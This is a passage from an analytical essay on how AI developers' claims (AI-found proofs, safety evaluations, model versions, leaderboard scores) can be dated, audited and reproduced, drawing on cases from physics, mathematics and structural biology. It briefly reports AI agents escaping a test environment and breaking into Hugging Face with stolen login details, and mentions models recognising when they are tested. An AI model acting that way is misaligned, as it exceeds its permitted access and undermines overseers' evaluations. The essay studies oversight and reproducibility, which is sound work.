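If their data was eligible, someone would have to examine the training set. A dated list would show which collections of data OpenAI had used for each checkpoint and when it had gathered them. This matters because the model was still in training during the attempt, and OpenAI gave its agents a newer version partway through. If the list included Codex sessions from the spring, an auditor could search them for distinctive passages from the pair's drafts, even without the customers' names. Finding a passage would prove that the model had trained on it, but not that the passage had affected the proof. To test that, OpenAI would have to train a second model without the drafts and see whether it still succeeded, which would be very expensive.

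*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even a correct proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. Lean can confirm every line of OpenAI's argument without answering the question about Codex.

### What a rumour gives away

OpenAI admits that the rumour set off its attempt. Altman wrote that his staff had heard Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and "were curious if ours could do it too". It is harder to establish whether they also learned how to do it from the rumour.

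Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard the word "forced". The official prize description lists four ways to win, labelled A to D. A and B require a proof that flows stay smooth, while C and D require a blow-up and allow a smooth outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge were quietly following the route through C and D that the Madrid mathematicians had opened, and he knew of almost nobody else who was. He doubted that a model given only the problem statement would choose that route within days.

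OpenAI replies that it assigned all four versions to separate groups of agents, and that its proof and the pair's "differ significantly". Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck told a press briefing the model had solved Euler by entirely different means from the pair's, but adds that the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the Madrid mathematicians' published work would have pointed them towards a similar method.

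The timing within that week would be more informative. OpenAI says that it moved its agents to Navier–Stokes after about a hundred of them had solved the unforced Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. If those hundred started with the rest, they finished between Thursday morning and Friday morning. Buckmaster sent his email on the Thursday, and Bubeck says that Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee on the Wednesday. So OpenAI may have switched problems within a day or two of hearing from both men. This could easily be a coincidence, since OpenAI's explanation puts the switch at the same time. Buckmaster also recalls someone on the call saying that the team had started with the unforced problem, but OpenAI doesn't say in its post when it assigned versions C and D. A log could show whether it assigned them on the first day or only after the messages arrived, though not what staff had heard informally.

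Willison compares the episode with computer security, where people who hear that a flaw exists can now set agents to find it. In mathematics, too, a rival who hears a rumour that somebody has solved a problem has reason to think the search is worth paying for. OpenAI's search took several million dollars of computing. Even a sealed record could alert rivals in the same way if its public label named the problem, so the pair would have needed a label as vague as "mathematics, August 2026".

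The mathematician Terence Tao worries that researchers may stop sharing promising directions, which he thinks would reverse centuries of open science. In remarks that Willison (2026) reposted on 9 September, he wrote that even a rumour can bring "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" to bear on a problem before the original project has run its course. arXiv protects authors only once they have posted a paper, so it cannot help if a colleague mentions their project before it is finished.

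### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, Tao (2026) announced "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", a joint declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao. A week later it had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). As Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, the signatories argue that mathematics exists to advance human understanding as well as to solve problems, and that the "mass production" of AI proofs endangers this. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

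The declaration bears on priority. Just as physicists give no credit for stealing from a preprint, mathematicians could give less credit for a first proof and more for the ideas that explain it, so that a company would gain less by finishing a proof a few days early. But OpenAI doesn't depend on credit from mathematicians the way a young physicist depends on credit from other physicists. It says it published the result to report on its models' progress and does not intend to claim the prize. Its announcement on X had drawn 73.2 million views by the time Popular AI reproduced it.

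Mathematicians are also divided. Gowers (2026) explains his refusal in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, a post that Tao republished on his own blog. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the signatories' objections to seem weaker over time. He argues that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and that they now accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb.

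### An enzyme and a pair of proofs

A dispute in biology began the same month. Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them.

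This closely resembles the Navier–Stokes case, with Anthropic now in OpenAI's position. A sealed record could show when the Copenhagen team had its result. Anthropic's dated prompts would show how much its staff had guided the agents, and a list of training data would let an auditor check the denial. Independent discovery is also a serious possibility, because two groups searching the same databases can find the same enzyme.

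The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP fit the pattern only in part, because the rivals were two companies rather than a company and a customer. The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, implies that certain algebraic expressions are far harder to calculate than others that look much like them. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic released an AI-written proof on 23 November and OpenAI followed with its own, both with versions for Lean. The release times show which paper came out first, but not which company found its proof first, or whether OpenAI started or sped up its work because it had heard about Anthropic's proof. Outsiders would need dated logs from both companies to tell.

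## Whether readers can test the claim

Anyone who doubts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof can run the Lean file and see whether it passes. Readers have no similar way to check a developer's claim that its model is too weak to help someone make a biological weapon. Readers of physics and mathematics preprints often can't check the work quickly either, and what they need depends on the claim. One famous proof could be checked from the text alone, but testing a new material required a laboratory, and explaining why neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light required inspecting a cable underground.

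### Perelman's proof

In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted three papers on arXiv that proved the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture gives a way to recognise a three-dimensional sphere, however distorted, by checking whether every loop in the shape can shrink to a point.

Perelman's papers were short and skipped many steps. Kleiner and Lott filled them in with *Notes on Perelman's papers*. They posted notes on the first paper in June 2003, a version covering the two main papers in September 2004, and a further version in May 2006. They found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but nothing that Perelman's own methods could not repair. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a separate account in 2006, which was 366 pages long, more than five times the length of the originals, according to *Perelman, Poincare, and the Ricci Flow* (2008). Science News' *Million-dollar math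 prize awarded, but not necessarily accepted* reports that dozens of mathematicians worked on the details for several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) then consulted two committees before it awarded the prize.

These people needed years of training, Perelman's papers and the earlier mathematics he built on, but no special equipment or unpublished data.

Perelman's papers complicate Ginsparg's point that arXiv's dated versions settle disputes about premature claims. The papers left out many details, but mathematicians still credited him with the proof because others could work out the missing steps from his ideas.

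### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

On 23 September 2011 the physicists who run OPERA, a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos sent from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds too early. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass easily through rock. Light would take about 2.44 milliseconds to cover the 730 kilometres, so the neutrinos seemed to beat it by

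(60 × 10⁻⁹) ÷ (2.44 × 10⁻³) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

or 25 parts in a million. The excess was six times the estimated uncertainty, according to *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012). OPERA's members had spent months looking for a mistake. They put the paper on arXiv and asked other physicists to examine it, as CERN explained in its announcement.

In November they repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of particles, and about 20 more neutrinos arrived early. This ruled out an error in how they had matched neutrinos to the long pulses, but the new test relied on the same clock.

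OPERA timed its neutrinos using a signal that travelled from the surface to the detector through an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre. Nobody could remeasure the fibre's delay until the experiment stopped taking data for the year. Giacomelli (2013), in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity*, gives an insider's account of what followed. Between 6 and 8 December, the team found that a poor connection had delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. Correcting for this made the neutrinos slower than light, which also made no sense, and a young colleague said, "let us hope that there is not a second error".

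Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) report in the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the detector's clock ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. The clock reset every 0.6 seconds, so it could gain up to 74 nanoseconds before each reset. This error partly cancelled another one.

The team could also date the bad connection. About two cosmic-ray particles a week passed through OPERA and then through another detector, LVD, 160 metres away. The time between the two signals jumped in August 2008 and back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fibre. The fault had therefore affected all the data in the original paper.

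In March 2012 the neighbouring ICARUS team, which had its own clock, reported seven neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. CERN sent a special beam to four Gran Sasso detectors in May, and by 8 June all four teams had reported the same speed. In OPERA's new measurement, the neutrinos arrived 0.6 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, well within the margin of error (*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, 2012).

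OPERA took up suggestions from readers of the preprint, but nobody could have found a loose connection by reading. People with access to the equipment had to find the fault, and neighbouring experiments with separate clocks had to confirm the neutrinos' correct speed.

### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, two papers appeared on arXiv within hours of each other. Both claimed that LK-99, a grey compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Known superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure. The first paper had three authors, and the second had six, including two of those three. The order of the papers might have mattered a great deal if the material had worked.

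The ingredients for LK-99 were cheap and the papers included a recipe, so laboratories in several countries immediately tried to make it. Within weeks, *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) reported one team's second failed attempt to reproduce the claimed superconductivity. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) found that no experiment had yet reproduced it, and attributed the varied results to uneven samples and an imprecise recipe.

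Copper sulphide, an impurity in the original sample, probably caused the drop in resistance. It changes crystal structure near 400 kelvin (about 127 °C), where the Korean researchers had seen resistance collapse. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu2S* (2023) describes a mixture of LK-99 and copper sulphide whose resistance fell sharply at about that temperature, though not to zero. In September another team washed the impurity out with ammonia solution and was left with a semiconductor, as *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) reports.

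The most informative test, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), came in November. It followed the original recipe closely and found much the same electrical and magnetic effects. A sample free of copper sulphide showed none of them, while pure copper sulphide produced similar ones by itself, so the original conclusion was wrong even though the measurements were repeatable.

| Preprint | Who checked it | What they used | Time taken |
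|---|---|---|---|
| Perelman's proof | Dozens of mathematicians | The papers and earlier mathematics | Three to four years for full written accounts |
| Faster-than-light neutrinos | OPERA's own members and neighbouring teams | The equipment, separate clocks and a new beam | Five months to announce the faults, eight and a half to settle the matter |
| LK-99 | Laboratories in several countries | A recipe, cheap ingredients and ordinary instruments | Weeks to cast doubt, about four months to explain the effects |

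### What it takes to repeat a safety test

To check whether Larkfield's imaginary model scored 61 per cent on its biology test, an outsider would need the version the company tested, the 200 questions, the marking rules and the prompting method. The released product could not be used instead, because Larkfield switched the safeguards off for the test and the product would refuse most such questions.

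If the company supplied a version without safeguards but kept the questions secret, the outsider could write 200 new ones. Suppose the model then scored 54 per cent. If the model tends to answer each question the same way every time, so that Larkfield's five runs add little, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.61 × 0.39/200 + 0.54 × 0.46/200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. A gap of 7 points or more would arise by chance about 16 per cent of the time, even if the two sets of questions were equally hard. If they weren't, the comparison would mean even less.

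*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need to test common types of claim and what developers tend to leave out.

| Claim | What an outsider needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful requests | The requests, marking rules and model version | The requests and instructions to markers |
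| Training cut toxic answers by 80% | The weights from before that training, the training settings and the software that scored the answers | Nearly all of it |
| Outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons | The test procedure, its scope and the reason for the threshold | The procedure and the reason |
| The model poses little risk to critical infrastructure | The method, marking rules and testers' qualifications | A clear method and any independent access |

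Anyone with an account can still try to refute a claim that the released model cannot do something, since one success is enough. But even a perfect rerun of the biology test would only reproduce the score. The outsider would still have to work out what the score means, just as the laboratories that saw LK-99's resistance drop had to work out what the drop meant.

### The argument that the biggest claims are the hardest to rerun

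Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most of machine learning, researchers must disclose more as their claims become more important, but that frontier AI safety often works the other way round. They call this an "evidential inversion". A researcher who reports a score on a standard image-recognition test usually releases the code, the weights and the test. But a developer who concludes that a model is safe enough to release may publish only a summary, although governments and customers will rely on it.

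The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100 and found that none adequately disclosed how far test questions overlapped with training data. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosing information about the model itself.

Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk report, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model separately. They consider Anthropic about as cooperative in this case as any company has been. But Anthropic redacted important parts of the risk report, and its tests of the model's abilities relied largely on internal methods, so nobody outside the company could rerun them.

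The evidence supports a tendency better than a law. Vishwarupe and colleagues assigned the levels of consequence and reproducibility themselves and did not try to rerun a sample of published claims. The transparency index covers far more than safety tests. Part of the pattern has a good explanation, since questions about making weapons are both the most consequential and the most dangerous to publish.

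They also cite research showing that models can recognise when someone is testing them, and that comparisons of how often attacks succeed may rest on poor measurements. Rerunning a flawed test would repeat its errors, but outsiders who had the test could look for the flaws, as the teams that made LK-99 did with the original recipe.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, to sort safety claims into three tiers. Authors would normally publish everything needed to rerun a test. If that was too risky, a confidential panel would examine the material. If the panel couldn't see it either, authors could still describe the result, but only as background, and could not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release.

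The third rule is the most useful part of the proposal, because it would reduce what a company gains by withholding its evidence. But it would apply only to papers that companies submit to the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. Companies may want it for their research, but they already release models on the basis of system cards that no conference has reviewed.

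### How particle physics copes

The biggest claims in particle physics are also hard to check by rerunning the experiment, because nobody can build a second Large Hadron Collider. Physicists generally trust these claims anyway, and Junk and Lyons (2020) explain why in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*.

Two of the collider's detectors, ATLAS and CMS, record the same kinds of collision with different equipment, and each has its own team of more than 3,000 physicists. Both teams found the Higgs boson in 2012. They compete to be first, and members of one team often review the other's papers for journals.

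Each collaboration also questions its own results at length. At CDF, an American detector, a working group heard every analysis twice and expected answers to its questions before approving even a preliminary result. A committee of colleagues who had not done the work then reviewed the paper, and the whole collaboration commented in at least two rounds. This could take months or years. Members who still disagreed could take their names off the paper, although Delfanti found that physicists rarely do this and that colleagues disapprove when they do.

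Physicists also hide the answer from themselves while they decide how to analyse the data. In 1981 a group at Stanford reported signs of free quarks, which are quarks outside larger particles and which many other experiments had failed to find. The group levitated tiny niobium balls and measured their electric charge. Of 39 measurements, 14 gave the fractional charge of a quark. But the researchers could see each answer while they decided whether to keep the measurement and how to correct it. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that a computer add a secret random number to every result until they had made those decisions, and the group published no further results from the experiment.

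A result can be wrong even after independent groups confirm it. In 2003 four experiments reported a particle made of five quarks, and six more found evidence for it over the next couple of years. Larger studies then found no sign of it, and physicists concluded that this particle did not exist.

AI developers could easily hide their scores in the same way until they had settled the analysis. Checking a result with a rival detector is harder to imitate, because testing one company's model does not check a claim about another's. The nearest equivalent is for several groups to test the same model, as four teams measured the same beam in May 2012. Government institutes already do some of this, and the audits and double-blind tests described earlier would add to it. But unlike ICARUS, which had its own clock, an outside tester usually depends on the developer for access to the model.

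Developers also review their reports internally, but their reviewers all work for one company. Members of a collaboration work for many universities and laboratories, so they can usually disagree without risking their jobs.

### One name, many systems

Readers can still see the first version of Perelman's first paper as it was posted in 2002, but a company can change a model on its servers overnight without renaming it.

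Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe the problem with a simple function:

r(i; c) = s

Here i is the name a user asks for, c is the context, such as the date and the user's country, and s is the configuration that answers. The configuration includes the weights, the company's standing instructions to the model, the filters, the search tools, the settings and the hardware. A name is stable if it leads to the same configuration in every context that matters. A safety claim about an unstable name is "unbound". The claim may have been true of the system that someone tested, but later readers can't find that system again.

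In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o shortly before could not tell whether their findings still applied.

Developers sell dated versions of some models, and researchers often treat these versions as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested six model names, including four dated versions, for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. From March to May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same prompt with the same settings from one account. They collected 69,600 "system fingerprints", codes that OpenAI returned with its replies and describes as identifying the configuration behind a reply. The most stable name, a version of GPT-4o dated 13 May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in fewer than a fifth of the replies.

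A new fingerprint may reflect only a different computer. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint means and no longer recommends using it. Ristea and Mavroudis did not measure whether the answers changed, so they have not shown that the dated models behaved differently from one week to the next. Their results do show that an outsider cannot use the fingerprint to confirm that a model is the one an evaluator tested.

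Two remedies have been proposed. The company could run the model on protected hardware that signs a record of the configuration with each answer, but this would be expensive and would need the company's cooperation. Alternatively, outsiders could regularly ask the model the same set of questions and watch for changes. This would detect many ordinary updates, but a dishonest company that recognised the questions could train a new version to answer them as the old one had.

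### When a training run ends

A register of training runs needs a rule for where one run stops and the next begins. If a run is any computation that changes a model's weights, every small update is a new run. If a run covers everything from the first calculation to the model's retirement, a single entry might describe systems that behave very differently.

Suppose Larkfield keeps working on its model after the July release.

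| Date | What happens | Hash of the weights | Does the July biology result still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Reinforcement learning ends | B | Yes, Larkfield tested these weights |
| 20 July | Release, with safeguards on | B | To the weights, but not to the whole product |
| 14 August | New standing instructions and a search tool | B | Uncertain, since search may help users |
| 3 September | Two days of training on users' ratings | C | Unknown without a new test |
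| 10 September | Rounding of the weights to save money | D | Probably, but the hash cannot show it |

Comparing hashes would expose a switch of weights between test and release, but it wouldn't measure how different the two models are. The hash stays the same on 14 August, when a new tool could make the product more dangerous, and changes on 10 September, when the model may behave almost exactly as before. Users can't compute the hash themselves because they never receive the weights, so they have to trust the company, an auditor or the hardware to confirm which weights are running.

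A workable rule would treat a run as ended whenever the developer tests a checkpoint, releases it or uses it as the starting point for another model. Each entry would give the hashes of the starting and final weights, so readers could trace a model back through its ancestors. Larkfield's training on users' ratings would get its own entry, starting from B and ending at C.

The start date is easier to agree on if the entry defines what counts as the start. Larkfield's pretraining began on 2 March, but its engineers may have trained small trial models in January to choose the settings. Any such trials belong in separate entries, if they are recorded at all, because none of their weights went into the final model.

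Vishwarupe and colleagues would similarly require authors to say whether they had tested a checkpoint from training, a version with weakened refusals, the launch version or the full product.

The rule is harder to apply if a company retrains its model every night. Software could file an entry for each version, but Larkfield's biology test took 12 days, so about a dozen newer versions would exist by the time it finished. The company would have to say in advance how much the model must change before it needs a new test. The amount of computation would be a poor guide, because a brief update can change behaviour a lot and many small updates can add up.

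### When the seller runs the test

A conflict of interest matters much more when readers can't check the result. Larkfield runs the biology test on its own model and will lose sales if the model fails. Some of LK-99's discoverers also had a conflict, because they worked for a small company in Seoul that had applied for patents on the material. Their conflict did little harm, since other laboratories could make LK-99 and measure it themselves.

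Particle physicists reduce the problem by dividing up the work. According to Junk and Lyons, experimenters almost never test theories they invented. Separate groups calibrate the detector for the whole collaboration, so a team that hopes for a discovery cannot adjust the calibration in its own favour, even unconsciously. An AI developer, by contrast, may build the model, design the test, set the threshold and announce the result.

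Particle physicists and AI companies also tend to hope for opposite results. A physicist searching for a new particle wants to find one, and must show that chance would produce such a strong signal less than once in three million attempts. A company with a model to sell would rather find no danger, and that result is easy to get because a short test or a clumsy prompt may be enough.

Physicists take a failed search seriously only if the experimenters can show that they would have seen the particle if it were there. The experimenters calculate in advance how weak a signal they could detect, and check that the same analysis picks up something known, called a "standard candle". Larkfield could run its test on an older model that experts know can give dangerous help. If that model also got a low score, the new model's low score would not be reassuring.

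A developer can have a stake in a result and still be right, and its staff know their system better than any outsider. OPERA's own members found both of their errors, even though the errors were embarrassing. But they had also asked the whole field to look for mistakes, and other teams nearby were measuring the same beam. If OPERA had missed the loose connection, those teams' results would still have shown that something was wrong.

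Outside reviewers may also have conflicts of interest. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had collaborated with the developer in the previous five years, which would worsen the shortage of qualified people.

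## Whether developers would deposit unfavourable results

arXiv cannot make anyone submit a paper. It has never needed to, because physicists want the early date for themselves, and in 2026 its main trouble was that people were submitting too much. AI developers would be just as eager to date some of their results, but they would have good reason to keep others quiet.

### Why physicists deposit early

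The sociologist Robert Merton described the motive in 1957. Once scientists publish a discovery, anyone can use it, and they keep only the recognition for making it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, quote his remark that property rights in science become "whittled down to just this one". Most of the recognition goes to whoever discloses first, so a physicist who doesn't release a finished paper may lose the only reward for the work.

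Researchers also feel pressure to post preprints because of jobs and grants. Ginsparg writes that recent preprints help departments judge how productive a job candidate is, and that a grant reviewer in a field that relies on arXiv would be surprised to find nothing new from the applicant there. Even so, experimenters who study solids and liquids took up arXiv more slowly than theorists, partly because they wanted referees' comments before they risked their reputations.

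The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that rewarding only the first discoverer also spreads researchers efficiently across different approaches. Suppose ten teams can choose between two methods for solving a problem. Method A has a 60 per cent chance of working and method B has a 40 per cent chance, independently of each other, and a method that works for one team works for every team that uses it. If every successful team got full credit, all ten would choose A, and they would have a 60 per cent chance of solving the problem.

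If only the first team gets credit, joining the crowd that uses A becomes less attractive. When all successful teams are equally likely to finish first, seven settle on A and three on B. The chance that at least one method works is then

1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76

or 76 per cent.

Strevens's argument applies where a second success adds little to the first, as with a second proof of the same theorem, but a second safety test can add a great deal because it may show that the first was wrong. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) raises a related objection about science in general, which is that Strevens assumes first findings hold up even though the priority rule systematically discourages anyone from repeating them. So a register that rewarded the first test of each model might attract too few second tests.

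### What a developer gains and loses

Customers and investors reward an AI company for showing that its model can do something new. A bad safety result may delay a release, help someone who sues the company, or persuade lawmakers to act. Early notice of a training run also helps rivals. Without a rule requiring deposits, companies would probably deposit evidence of new capabilities and withhold bad safety results and early notices of training runs.

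| Record | Reason to deposit early | Reason to hold back | Likely to arrive unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or scientific discovery | Credit and publicity | Few, once the work is finished | Yes, quickly |
| Record score on a test of ability | Customers and investors | Few | Yes, by release |
| Flaws found in other people's software | Credit for finding them | Attackers could use the details | Yes, sealed |
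| Safety test that clears the model | Reassures customers and regulators | A later test may contradict it | Yes, but perhaps only the best score |
| Start of a training run | Little | Informs rivals | No |
| Safety test that finds a danger | A defence if someone later alleges concealment | Delay, lawsuits and regulation | Seldom, or late |
| Repeated and abandoned tests | Almost none | They may make the published score less convincing | No |

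Companies' behaviour so far mostly fits this pattern. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents finished, and Anthropic lists hashes of thousands of software flaws. By contrast, OpenAI published its pretraining losses long after releasing most of the models they described.

Unfavourable results do sometimes become public. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that a large group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and, with stolen login details, broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. This very unfavourable record became public within weeks, but OpenAI may have had little choice, since Hugging Face could have disclosed the break-in itself.

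A rough sum shows how strong the motive for silence can be when nobody else knows. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company from earlier sections, finds a danger that would delay its release and cost it $100 million. It thinks outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering that it hid the result. If it cares only about money, it will disclose the result only if being caught would cost more than

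$100 million ÷ 0.10 = $1 billion

A state fine of $1 million is far below that, though lawsuits and lost customers might cost Larkfield that much. If a public list of planned tests raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, the figure would fall to $200 million, so the list would deter Larkfield as much as making the penalty five times larger. Many people at AI companies care about safety for its own sake, but they may not be the ones who decide what to publish.

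### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The clearest evidence of selective reporting by AI developers concerns ability rather than safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Software turns the votes into scores. A model with a lead of d points should win a share of its contests equal to

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

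so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could enter several private versions of a model, see their scores, and make public only the version they preferred. It counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, ahead of the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's entries on a separate leaderboard for vision models brought its total to 43. The paper found none from university laboratories. Most of the team worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

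"The Leaderboard Illusion" also tested the method by entering the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena, the leaderboard's operator. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Arena disputed much of the study.

| Point in dispute | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private testing | In simulations, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as votes accumulate |
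| The same model entered twice | Scores 17 points apart, with four models in between | Overlapping margins of error |
| Who may test privately | In practice, a few preferred companies | Any developer, if there is capacity; the policy has been public since March 2024 |

Both sides can be right about the identical entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap could easily be luck, but a company that may choose the higher of two scores benefits from that luck. How long the benefit lasts matters most, and Arena has a good answer, which is that new votes keep arriving after release and pull a lucky score back towards its true value. Arena estimates that the gain is small even before those votes arrive, since a model with an 11-point lead wins less than 52 per cent of its contests. It also objects that the simulated gains depend on how much the versions differ,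 a number Singh and colleagues chose.

Picking the best of 27 versions can even be good for users. Arena argues that a benchmark should help people find the best model, and Larkfield would likewise do well to test 27 checkpoints for safety and release the least dangerous. But the lowest of 27 danger scores is probably due partly to luck, so the company would need to retest that checkpoint on fresh questions. Chatbot Arena's voters supply new questions for free, but nobody does this for safety evaluations.

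The version tested may also differ from the one people can use. In an April 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reposted, the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters.

Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply to the study did not address the withheld scores, which would help people judge how well each company builds models. Arena already holds those scores, so keeping results with an outside body does not by itself make the unfavourable ones public. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. If a company tested more than ten versions, Arena plans to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. It still publishes results only for models that the public can use.

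### Safety tests that outsiders cannot count

Researchers could count Meta's private versions because members of the public were voting on them. A biology test run on a company's own servers leaves no public record, so outsiders do not know how many safety evaluations went unpublished in 2026. Ghosh and colleagues write that the choice of evaluations in developers' reports varies, which leaves gaps that are "extremely difficult to define". If a system card has no result for some test, the company may have got a bad score, found a fault in the test, or never run it. Medical registries have late and missing entries, but they can show which trials lack results.

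Outside evaluators depend heavily on what a company's employees tell them. One of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 says he was fired because of how he communicated with an evaluator.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was METR's technical contact during its audit of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The news broke on 1 October, and the three published a joint letter a week later.

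Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and IT never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News reports that their letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also deny leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They fear that the company may use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

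OpenAI said in a statement that a thorough investigation found the researchers it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not given specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR.

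The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. A company can legitimately keep secrets even from an evaluator it has hired, and an employee can share too much in good faith. The dismissals did not suppress METR's report, which had already appeared. Korbak's part of the dispute would be easier to judge if OpenAI and METR had agreed in writing on what METR could see, and if an independent person could compare that agreement with a dated log of what Korbak sent. The letter also says that current employees are afraid to speak up, and if they are, the next evaluator will probably learn less.

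### What racing does to quality

Credit for being first might lead developers to release more safety results, but it might also make them rush. Buckmaster and Alpöge felt that pressure in September, when they released their Euler result before their papers were ready. Structural biology offers better evidence because its main archive records both when a team finished and how good the work was.

Journals require biologists to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The archive dates the deposit and usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until the paper comes out, much like a sealed record. Hill and Stein used the dates to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, in which teams independently deposited the same structure before a rival's work became public.

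The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners, which still gave them 44 per cent of the combined total. The 822 biologists surveyed expected a much larger penalty, 59 per cent on average. They also put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent.

Reputation affected how citations were split. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 per cent of the pair's citations, whereas an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent. Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that the way news spreads through a scientific community can make the priority rule unfair to some of its members. A small auditing group that published the first test of a model might likewise get less attention than the developer's own later test.

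Hill and Stein's companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), measured how competition affects research. They estimated how many citations each protein structure would attract, using facts known before work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Compared with structures at the 10th percentile of estimated citations, those at the 90th were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to be part of a race. Teams finished these structures more than two months sooner, but the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, that would move a structure from the middle to just inside the bottom quarter. The quality measures are objective and include how fine a detail the experiment could detect.

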